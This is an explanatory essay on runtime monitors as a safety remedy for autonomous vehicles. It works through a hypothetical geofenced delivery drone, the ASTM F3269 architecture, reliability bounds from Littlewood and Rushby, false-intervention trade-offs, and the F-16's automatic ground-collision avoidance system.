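# Runtime monitors as a safety remedy in autonomous systems, and the cost of verifying them

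## The parts of a monitored system and the costs of adding a monitor

A runtime monitor is a module that observes a running system and checks whether a stated condition still holds. The condition can be simple, such as "the aircraft is inside this boundary" or "the two vehicles are at least 30 metres apart". When the condition fails, or is about to, the monitor triggers a protective action, usually a handover to a simpler controller. Engineers have put such monitors on aircraft, cars, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms. Runtime assurance is the wider design approach in which a monitor, a switch and a simple backup together bound the behaviour of a component that nobody has been able to verify.

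One example of a monitored system is a delivery drone whose planner is a neural network that turns camera images and position readings into steering commands many times a second. The town has closed a square of airspace, 200 metres on a side, over a hospital's helicopter pad. The manufacturer installs a geofence monitor alongside the planner. This small program compares the drone's position and speed with a map of the closed square and takes control from the planner before the drone crosses the boundary. The planner is the watched function, the component whose behaviour the monitor checks. The fallback is the manoeuvre that takes over, in this case braking to a hover.

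### Why engineers add a monitor

The alternative to a monitor is to show, before the first delivery, that the planner will not fly into the closed square, but flight testing cannot show this at the failure rates aviation demands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the commercial-aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers have to fly without a failure until that chance drops to 0.05, at about T = 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ that is three billion hours, which would take a thousand drones flying day and night some 340 years. A town might accept a much higher failure rate from a parcel drone. At 10⁻⁷ the same fleet would finish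 in about three and a half years, but retraining the planner would restart the count, because the hours are evidence only about the network that flew them.

Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers have mathematically verified some neural-network controllers, but that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. Ordinary certification is also difficult. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, but no particular weight in a network corresponds to a requirement such as "stay out of the square".

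With a monitor in place, engineers have to prove that the drone stays out of the square whatever the planner outputs. The proof involves a short program, some physics and a map, but not how the planner picks its route.

### The parts, as the aviation standard names them

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the standards organisation ASTM International, describes an architecture for runtime monitoring on unmanned aircraft. Developers must assure four of the components, which means producing enough evidence of rigorous development. They need not assure the complex function, which is the standard's term for the monitored function.

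The definition of a complex function includes any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. It therefore covers neural networks, an automotive part whose source code is unavailable, and even a human pilot, who is the complex function in the standard's worked example of ground-collision avoidance. ASTM still advises developers not to use a monitor as a substitute for good design of the complex function. A marked-up comparison of the two editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), preserves a related remark from 2017 that repeated takeovers in a single mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly.

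Sensor data enters through the input manager, which checks unverified data so that the other components can rely on it. Range checks catch impossible values. ASTM's example is a magnetometer heading stored as a 32-bit integer, which can hold values far outside 0 to 360 degrees. Consistency checks compare independent measurements against a model of how they should change together. If the drone's satellite receiver reports a jump of 80 metres while its accelerometers register nothing, one of them is wrong. The manager must also attach quality figures, such as accuracy and latency, to everything it passes on.

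The safety monitor then evaluates the drone's behaviour, the planner's commands, or both, and must select exactly one source of control at any moment. It must act before the drone reaches the fence. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which is all the states that currently break no rule, from the safe set, which is the subset from which the available controller can keep obeying the rules forever.

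For the drone, the difference between the two sets is a stopping distance. Let v be its speed towards the fence, a the deceleration it can manage, and τ the delay between a position reading and the start of braking. The fallback can stop the drone in time as long as the remaining distance d satisfies

d ≥ vτ + v²/2a.

For example, at 15 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the delay takes 7.5 metres and the braking 22.5, so the monitor must act at least 30 metres before the fence. In ASTM's vocabulary, the fence is the "predefined bounds" and the line 30 metres before it is the "trigger threshold". The design allows for crossing the threshold, but crossing the fence is a failure of the whole assembly, even if the monitor responded. The designer must quantify every delay in that sum, from the sensor reading through detection and handover to the end of the recovery.

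The switch accepts selections only from the monitor and must connect exactly one source of commands to the flight controls at all times. The designer also has to rule out harmful transients when control changes. For example, a drone banking hard under the planner must not tumble when the hover controller takes over.

The recovery function, or fallback, may use only assured data and must have a command ready at the moment it is selected. It has to keep the aircraft inside the bounds and, where possible, return it to a state in which the planner can resume. If it can't, the fallback may have to stay in control, as when a drone has stopped beside the fence and its planner is still steering toward the hospital. ASTM counts this as safe operation, even though the parcel is not delivered.

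None of these parts works everywhere, and the standard has a formula for where the assembly does. Engineers compute, for each fallback, the set of operating points at which they can assure that it keeps the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the set at which they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage of the system is

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

the points that at least one fallback and at least one monitor cover. The drone's braking figures may hold only up to a certain wind speed, and its position readings may fail between tall buildings. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, describe what to do about such gaps: develop another monitor or fallback, or disallow operation there. The second choice grounds the drone in winds that the planner might have handled perfectly well.

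### Watchdogs, switches and filters

Many computers have a cruder safeguard called a watchdog timer, a counter that the main program must restart at regular intervals, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the hardware resets the computer or puts its outputs into a safe state. The watchdog will not detect a planner that steers at the hospital but still restarts the timer on schedule. Engineers can make the restart conditional on self-tests, which makes a watchdog somewhat more like a monitor, but checking behaviour requires a model of behaviour, with positions, speeds, a map and a stopping distance. Each of these adds possible errors that a counter does not have.

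A behavioural monitor can intervene by switching from the planner's command to a fallback's, a design called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and co-authors proposed the term in 1998, and Sha took it into aerospace in 2001 under the motto of using simplicity to control complexity. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the monitor computes at each time step the state that the planner's command would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the command passes through unchanged. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command. The guarantee follows by induction. The drone starts in the safe set, the monitor accepts only commands that keep it there, and the fallback keeps it there because the engineers defined the set that way. The argument does not depend on the planner, but it depends heavily on the model that predicts the next state, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantees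 no longer hold when the real system differs greatly from its model.

Designers can compute the safe set in advance, which leaves little to compute in flight but becomes intractable for complicated dynamics. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. This works for more systems but requires more computation, and it becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs.

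Opinions differ on how thoroughly engineers must verify the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues report that one school calls for heavy verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Another allows an unverified fallback, even a neural network, to propose escape trajectories. The monitor simulates each proposed trajectory and approves it only if it is safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the drone follows the last approved one. This approach leaves fewer components to verify, but safety depends more on the monitor's simulation.

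Switching is abrupt, and a drone near the threshold can flip back and forth as the planner pushes forward and the fallback brakes. This fault, called chattering, wears out actuators. Designers can latch the switch so that the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition holds. They can also replace the switch with a safety filter, which alters the planner's command as little as safety allows. Hobbs and colleagues describe the standard form, in which the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the planner's command, subject to constraints of the form a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0 that keep the state x in the safe set. If the planner steers diagonally at the fence, the filter reduces the motion towards the fence and leaves the motion along it unchanged, so the drone passes the hospital and delivers its parcel.

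The filter needs derivatives of the dynamics and generally more computing power than a switch. Its guarantee also requires proof that meeting the constraints keeps the drone in the safe set, and that from every state in that set, some command within the motors' limits meets the constraints. Without the second proof, the solver might find no valid command when the drone is ten metres from the fence.

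### What can go wrong, and what has to work

A missed intervention occurs when a monitor fails to act, or acts too late. A false intervention occurs when it acts even though the watched function was behaving safely. For a fixed quality of sensing, moving the threshold outwards reduces missed interventions but increases false ones. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each error. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the way is unacceptable and a false alarm means somebody has to take the stairs. False interventions matter more if the fallback is itself hazardous, as it would be for a drone that could only stop by cutting its motors.

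The safety claim "this drone stays out of the square" depends on a set of parts that must all work correctly, called the trusted base. These are the monitor, the switch, the fallback, the input manager, the position sensors, the map, the motors, and the parts of the computer that run the software. The system is designed this way so that the planner does not have to be in the trusted base.

Trusting these parts requires both verification and validation, for which Hobbs and colleagues give the usual pair of questions, whether the engineers built the system right and whether they built the right system. Verification shows that the code and hardware correctly check the condition in the specification, so that the monitor triggers when d falls below vτ + v²/2a. Validation shows that this condition is the one that safety requires. A verified monitor does not ensure safety if the surveyor drew the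 square around the wrong building, or if a drone carrying a heavy parcel in a tailwind brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 5.

The amount of evidence a component needs depends on its assurance level, which is the rigour of development and checking that regulators require. The level is stricter for components whose failure would be worse. Civil aviation grades these levels by letter, with A the strictest.

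### The bargain, and why it needs isolation

The central trade in runtime assurance is to apply rigour to the components that bound a complex function instead of to the function itself. Engineers first work out the level that the function would have needed if safety had depended on it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound it must then meet that same level. If a planner would have needed level A, the monitor, switch, fallback and input manager must all meet level A, but the planner no longer has to. The manufacturer benefits only if these components are easier to bring to that level than the planner would have been.

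Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying a monitor generally takes less work than verifying the planner it watches. The monitor has no performance goals to complicate it, its verification gets no harder as the planner grows, and nobody has to repeat that work when the planner is replaced. This is persuasive for a geofence, because the condition fits on one line and the drone can measure everything in it. It is much less persuasive for a condition like "do not hit a pedestrian", where the monitor first has to detect the pedestrian. Even level A verification leaves some chance of a fault in the monitor, and Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the function it watches.

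This arrangement also assumes that the planner cannot interfere with the monitor. If both programs share memory on one processor, a stray write from the planner can corrupt the map of the closed square, or the planner can occupy the processor during the half second when the monitor needs to act. The planner is then back in the trusted base, and there is no longer a reason to exempt it from verification.

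A monitor can also interfere with the system it watches. Suppose the manufacturer develops the geofence monitor to a low assurance level, because it considers the monitor only an extra precaution, and runs it without isolation alongside the program that keeps the drone upright. A bug makes the monitor overrun its time slot, the stabilising program misses its deadline, and the drone falls. All the evidence for the stabilising program was valid only if no lower-assurance software could disturb it. A monitor without isolation must therefore meet at least the assurance level of the system it watches, even when nobody relies on it for safety.

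Separate hardware lifts that requirement by cutting the paths between the programs. An operating system that partitions memory and processor time also lifts it, but the partitioning then becomes part of the trusted base. Neither protects against a monitor that takes control at the wrong moment, because the switch is a deliberate path between the programs. A monitor with authority over the controls therefore needs an assurance level that reflects the harm its false interventions could do. In F3269, ASTM recommends partitioning as a best practice but does not require it, and excludes the integration of hardware and software from the standard's scope. A manufacturer can follow the standard and still have to make most of this argument.

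### Where the standard and the regulators stand

F3269 does not appear to have changed since 2021. ASTM listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, and a document history shows no later edition as of June 2026. Following the practice does not amount to certification. ASTM wrote in the 2021 text that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions, and that it expected the practice to provide a way to do so.

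The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been closely involved in the work. One of its software specialists contributed to the standard an example in which a monitor bounds an autopilot that learns in flight. A NASA report by Brat and Pai makes preliminary recommendations on runtime assurance to inform the FAA and help develop regulations. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses runtime assurance among other strategies and describes uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence. In July 2026, the FAA's technical centre published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, on a learned system at level A. That report carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy.

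EASA, the European aviation regulator, has a "specific" category of drone operations in which requirements scale with the risk of each mission. Nagarajan and colleagues think monitors could be useful in this category, because a geofence that keeps an aircraft away from populated areas lowers the risk the operator must address. The German Aerospace Center designed such a system for a cargo drone, with flight termination as the fallback. None of these documents records a regulator accepting runtime assurance as a general replacement for ordinary certification.

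### What a monitor costs

Each added part can fail, and ASTM requires the designer to detect and handle failures of the runtime-assurance components too, so designers tend to add monitors for the monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe failure monitors, which stop the system from acting on a dead or stale sensor, and interlock monitors, which block a manoeuvre when it would do damage, as it might while a drone is lowering a parcel on a cable. Protecting a second boundary adds another problem. If the drone is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time, separate monitors will call for separate manoeuvres, and some logic has to rank them. If avoiding the ground ranks first, the drone may climb across the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues note that a single integrated design can find a better manoeuvre, but with a large increase in cost and schedule.

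All of this logic needs to be verified to the assurance level required for relying on a monitor, and the evidence has to cover the parts working together. Separate modules are easier to verify individually, but they make the component that chooses between them harder to verify. The physics model also needs validation for every load and wind condition in which the operator wants to fly.

A monitor also uses resources that the mission needs. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, built a monitor for a drone that must avoid no-fly zones on a limited budget of energy, computing and communication. The drone estimates its position by matching photographs against stored images, and it can switch on satellite positioning for a better estimate, which uses more of the budget. At each step the monitor predicts a probability distribution over the drone's coming trajectory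 and tells the drone to continue, collect more data, or change course. If the prediction is uncertain and the budget has run out, the drone has to change course. Limiting sensing to save resources therefore leads to detours, some of them needless. Duracz and colleagues warn that the computing overhead may be considerable, and that false alarms may destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe and stable.

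The first cost that operators notice is lost performance. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the 2017 edition warned that nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence and operational efficiency. A cautious monitor also reduces performance without raising an alarm, because it shrinks the space in which the planner may work. A fixed buffer of 30 metres around the hospital's square raises the closed area from 40,000 square metres to about 67,000. A monitor that recomputes the stopping distance at every step lets slow drones use most of that added area, since at 5 metres per second they need a buffer of only 5 metres. However, it also needs a trustworthy speed reading and adds more code to verify.

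## How much risk a monitor removes

Whether the monitor justifies these costs depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose the drone's planner steers into the closed square on one in 10,000 flights past the hospital, and the geofence monitor, tested by itself, fails to stop the drone in one trial in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one intrusion in 100 million flights. This calculation is valid only if the two programs fail independently, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to fail on flights where the planner fails than on other flights.

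### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

In the 1980s, software engineers tested the assumption that failures are independent, in work on N-version programming. In this method, several programmers write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 versions written separately from the same requirements. According to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for that one programming problem. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming*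 (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them.

Programs written by different people don't fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1% of the drone's flights are hard, perhaps because gusts between tall buildings disturb both the steering and the position readings. On a hard flight each program independently fails with probability 0.1, and on other flights neither fails. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula, in which the joint failure probability is the product of the two rates plus the covariance of the two programs' difficulty across inputs.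 Hardly anyone can estimate that covariance for a real system.

Using different programs still helps. Littlewood and Rushby cite Airbus flight controls, which use diverse software and have flown for decades with apparently no critical failure where the diversity applies. But such a record takes years of service to build, and it gives no figure for how much diversity would help the next system.

### A bound for a monitor that may be perfect

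Bev Littlewood came to the problem in the early 1990s while working on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they are faultless, and was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands (occasions when it has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby propose estimating how likely the simple system is to contain any fault, instead of how often it fails.

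A channel is called "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. A perfect geofence monitor may depart from a detail of its requirements document, as long as the drone never enters the square because of it. But a monitor that follows a mistaken document exactly is imperfect.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If A succeeds, or if B is perfect, the system is safe. That leaves the case in which A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about it, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

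P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step assumes independence, which is justified here. B either has a fault or does not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault gives no information about whether A will fail on this flight. The argument holds even if some flights are harder than others, because it does not depend on which flights B fails on.

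For p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁶. Suppose a hundred towns each have a monitor from an equally careful team. On average, 99 of the monitors have no fault, and in those towns the drones never enter the square. The other monitor has a fault and, in the worst case, never prevents an intrusion, so its town gets an intrusion on one demand in 10,000 for as long as it keeps the software. One in a million is the average over all the towns, and nobody knows in advance which town has the faulty monitor.

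A monitor greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. By the rule used earlier to exclude flight testing, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes three million demands without a failure. Showing 10⁻⁴ for the planner alone takes 30,000, and analysis of the monitor has to supply the other factor of a hundred. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can credibly establish rates down to about 10⁻⁴, provided that test cases occur as often as they would in real operation and testers can reliably tell success from failure. The planner therefore still needs a measured failure rate. ARP 4754, an aircraft-development guideline they cite, likewise allows a level C function with a level A monitor in place of a level A function, which relaxes the requirements on the function but doesn't remove them.

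The evidence for p_B consists of a formal specification, a machine-checked proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. If the final evaluation finds even one fault, the engineers can no longer claim the channel is perfect and have to replace all of it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. p_B is the least well-supported number in the argument because it is mostly expert judgement about how often careful teams leave a fault behind, whereas a failure rate comes from counting failures.

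### When the two numbers are themselves uncertain

The bound assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be correlated. If the planner keeps failing in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the closed square, and that doubt applies to the monitor too.

Suppose she is 99% sure that the developers understood it, in which case p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻². In the remaining 1% of cases, p_A is 10⁻² and the monitor is certainly faulty, so p_B is 1. On average, p_A is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ and p_B is about 0.02, and multiplying these averages gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The correct calculation multiplies p_A by p_B within each case and then averages the results. This gives about 10⁻⁴, which is about 25 times higher, because almost all of the risk comes from the 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding.

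Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by estimating separately the probability C that a fault common to both channels exists, and assuming that the system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes, to a close approximation,

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause faults. In the drone example this turns 10⁻⁶ into 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. After that, more work on the monitor buys almost nothing, since cutting P_B to 10⁻⁴ would only bring the total down to 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby accept that one may read this as a warning against claims of extremely high reliability in general.

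Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a way to do without C, with the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however the two beliefs are related, but it leaves a 15% doubt and no estimate of how likely the system is to fail if that doubt is justified.

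### Why a complicated monitor earns no credit

The whole benefit comes from p_B being small. If the monitor is so complicated that it almost certainly has a fault somewhere, p_B is close to 1 and the bound is about p_A, the same as with no monitor, even if the monitor fails on only one demand in 10,000. Such a monitor probably does prevent some accidents, but the engineers can't calculate how many without the covariance, which they don't have.

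The geofence comparison may well be faultless, and tools that generate monitor code from a formal specification are meant to support the same claim. A neural network that detects pedestrians will miss some of them, so its p_B is 1, and its developers can only argue from measured failure rates, which raises the problems with independence. Each rule added to a simple monitor may catch another kind of failure, but it also raises the chance of a fault, and the bound gets worse in proportion.

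### The risk that the monitor adds

A reactor's protection system acts only on demand, but a drone's planner steers continuously, and the monitor has to notice when the planner goes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore rework the argument using rates per hour. The rate of missed interventions is at most M₁ + F_A × P_B1. F_A is the planner's failure rate, P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure, and M₁ covers whatever the planner and monitor share, such as a satellite receiver that feeds both. M₁ has the same role in the sum as C, but it concerns identifiable hardware and mechanisms, and they think good design can make it small.

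False interventions have their own rate, at most M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could trigger it needlessly, F_B2 is how often it would do so if it had one, and M₂ again covers shared mechanisms. With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of a missed and a false intervention,

risk per hour ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B2 P_B2).

The second bracket, which covers false interventions, does not include the planner's failure rate. A missed intervention requires both a planner failure and a monitor fault, but a monitor fault alone can cause a false intervention during any hour of normal flight. Without the monitor, the false-intervention term would be zero. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a P_B1 of 10⁻³ is enough to reduce the risk of missed interventions substantially. If false interventions are dangerous, P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³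 if failure-free testing also supports an F_B2 of 10⁻³.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows how dangerous a false intervention can be. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the bus, and the instrument displays went blank temporarily during the recovery. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) uses the case as an example of a mitigation that may be more hazardous than the fault. The monitor correctly checked the condition its designers had chosen, so proving the code correct would have lowered P_B2 without reducing the danger. How well a condition indicates the underlying event varies from one occasion to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat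 it as a matter of reliability and do not apply the idea of perfection to it.

Guarding against false interventions can cause missed ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels independently and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had reported their own failure. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to suppress false alarms from the less accurate unit. They would have preferred a monitor on how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and probably with few false alarms. They think monitors should check conditions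 taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, because certified software usually meets its detailed requirements and mistakes tend to be in the requirements themselves.

### Why most interventions can be needless

False interventions can outnumber necessary ones by a wide margin even when the monitor is very accurate. Take a geofence monitor that checks the drone's position ten times a second, or n = 36,000 times an hour. Let the chance of a false alarm be ε = 10⁻⁶ per check, and let the planner really head for the square h = 10⁻⁴ times an hour, once in 10,000 hours. If the monitor catches every real case, the share of interventions that are necessary is

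h / (h + nε) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.036) ≈ 0.3%.

In 10,000 hours, the monitor makes one necessary intervention and about 360 needless ones. For half of the interventions to be necessary, ε would have to fall to about 3 in a billion. A better planner reduces the share of interventions that are necessary. If the planner went wrong a tenth as often, there would be 3,600 needless interventions for each necessary one.

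These figures are illustrative, but they imply that the monitor is worth having if an intrusion over the helicopter pad is more than 360 times as bad as a needless stop. A drone that hovers for a few seconds and then carries on easily meets that condition, but one that has to cut its motors probably does not.

The calculation also treats each check as an independent chance of error, but a bad position reading usually persists, so in practice false alarms come in clusters. Requiring three alarms in a row before the drone brakes would therefore not cut the false-alarm rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁸. Multiplying the failure rates would again be a mistake, because one reflected satellite signal can spoil all three readings. Waiting for two more readings also takes 0.2 seconds, which moves the trigger line for a drone at 15 m/s from 30 to 33 metres before the fence.

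### Bounding false alarms over a whole run

Even with a small error rate per check, a false alarm can become likely over a long flight. At 10⁻⁶ per check, the chance of at least one in 100 hours is about 97% if the checks are independent. Two papers from 2026 instead bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In both, the monitor tracks a certificate, which is a function of the system's state that engineers use to prove safety when the surroundings are partly random. For the drone, the certificate might be a number that grows as the drone nears the fence and is at least 1 beyond it. If the number's average value never rises from one step to the next, a drone that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever crossing the fence. The proof relies on a model of the wind, and the monitor checks for evidence that the real wind has made the proof invalid.

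The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) collects that evidence with a betting scheme. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it before each observation. If the certificate's value then rises by more than the proof allows, the wealth grows. Otherwise it shrinks or stays the same. As long as the proof's condition holds, no staking strategy makes the wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the run. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

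The method assumes that the monitor observes the state directly and can calculate in advance how far the certificate could fall in one step. It gives no comparable guarantee that every violation will trigger an alarm. In one benchmark, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's output by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition throughout every run, and each of their three monitors raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. When the output was weakened by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. At ten checks a second, that is two to four minutes, far too late for a drone 30 metres from a fence. Such a monitor can alert an operator that the safety proof no longer fits the conditions, but the drone still needs the geofence.

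*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for certificates learned from data. The test restarts with every episode, such as a single flight, so its limit on false alarms applies per flight. At 5%, a thousand flights could produce 50 false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across those thousand flights below 5% requires dividing the 5% among them, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000 and makes real violations harder to detect. Designers can also lower the threshold early in a flight to get faster warnings, but with the paper's setting for early detection over 400 steps, this raises a 5% limit to about 14%. The monitor needs little computation, taking 0.43 milliseconds per step in a test on a robot-control network.

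In both papers, a false alarm is an alarm raised while the certificate's condition still holds. A drone can be safe when the condition fails, and Cao and colleagues point out that a system can also drift towards danger without an alarm if its behaviour stays consistent with the condition. The theorems cover errors caused by unlucky data but not a bug in the monitor's code, which P_B2 measures.

Another approach treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a model by Kaczmarek that derives a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period from the monitor's measured rates of missed and false alarms and its distribution of delays. The model needs no claim of perfection, so it could apply to monitors that get no credit under the Littlewood and Rushby bound, but it requires error rates that stay the same in service.

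Al-Eryani objects that an attacker has no error rate. He studies mobile networks, where the monitor relies on measurements from handsets that an attacker may own. An attacker who controls enough of these measurements can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, and any monitor that relies only on those readings must misjudge one of the two cases. The attacker may not have to falsify anything, since a phone can accurately report a condition that its owner created on purpose.

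p_A also stops being valid under attack, because it describes randomly chosen demands. An attacker who knows what confuses the drone's planner can make it fail every time, so p_A is effectively 1 and the bound rises to p_B, which is 10⁻² in the example. A perfect monitor would still stop the drone at the fence, as long as the attacker cannot also feed the monitor false positions.

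## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The delivery drone and its failure rates are hypothetical. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, is probably the best-documented monitor that takes control of a real vehicle. The function it monitors is the human pilot. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes over the controls, pulls up, and gives control back to the pilot.

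Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up, or because a hard turn has drained blood from their brain and made them pass out. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only gave warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, thought the main weakness of these systems was the number of needless warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore.

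A warning also cannot help an unconscious pilot. In May 2016 a student over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe an audible alarm in the cockpit and three increasingly desperate radio calls from his instructor. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

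### What the system computes

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) sets out the steps. Mark Skoog managed the project for NASA, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer.

The computer uses the jet's current position, speed and attitude to predict the path of a recovery. In this prediction, the jet carries on as it is for a short delay, then a model of the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and the jet then climbs straight. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, stores and available thrust.

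Next, the computer takes ground heights around the predicted path from a stored digital map, groups them by distance from the aircraft, and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. This produces a simple side view of the terrain that takes little computation to compare with the recovery path. The method is somewhat pessimistic, since a peak off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead.

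Finally, the computer checks whether the recovery path clears this profile by a required minimum, with allowances for uncertainty in both. As long as it does, the system does not intervene, even if the pilot is diving straight at a mountain. When the clearance is about to fall below the minimum, the avionics request the recovery and the flight-control computer flies it. This is the approach described earlier, in which a monitor simulates the fallback at every step instead of storing a safe set.

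The system places little burden on the mission because it needs no additional sensors. It uses some computing capacity and a terrain map on a data cartridge, and it occasionally takes control from the pilot for a few seconds.

### Why preventing crashes comes last

The designers ranked their requirements, and avoiding the ground is at the bottom of the list:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
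3. Prevent collisions.

Skoog writes that the first requirement allows the system to manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse. The software therefore checks the integrity of its data before it requests a recovery and again before it flies one. Doubt about the data counts against acting, which means the designers accepted some missed interventions to avoid dangerous false ones.

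This order fits Littlewood and Rushby's point that a faulty monitor can intervene during any hour of normal flight. On the F-16, such an intervention would put a healthy jet into a 5-g pull-up, perhaps with another aircraft just above it.

Putting the mission ahead of preventing collisions also makes practical sense, because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level attack runs, and it would then prevent no collisions. So the second requirement probably saves more pilots than a stricter version of the third would.

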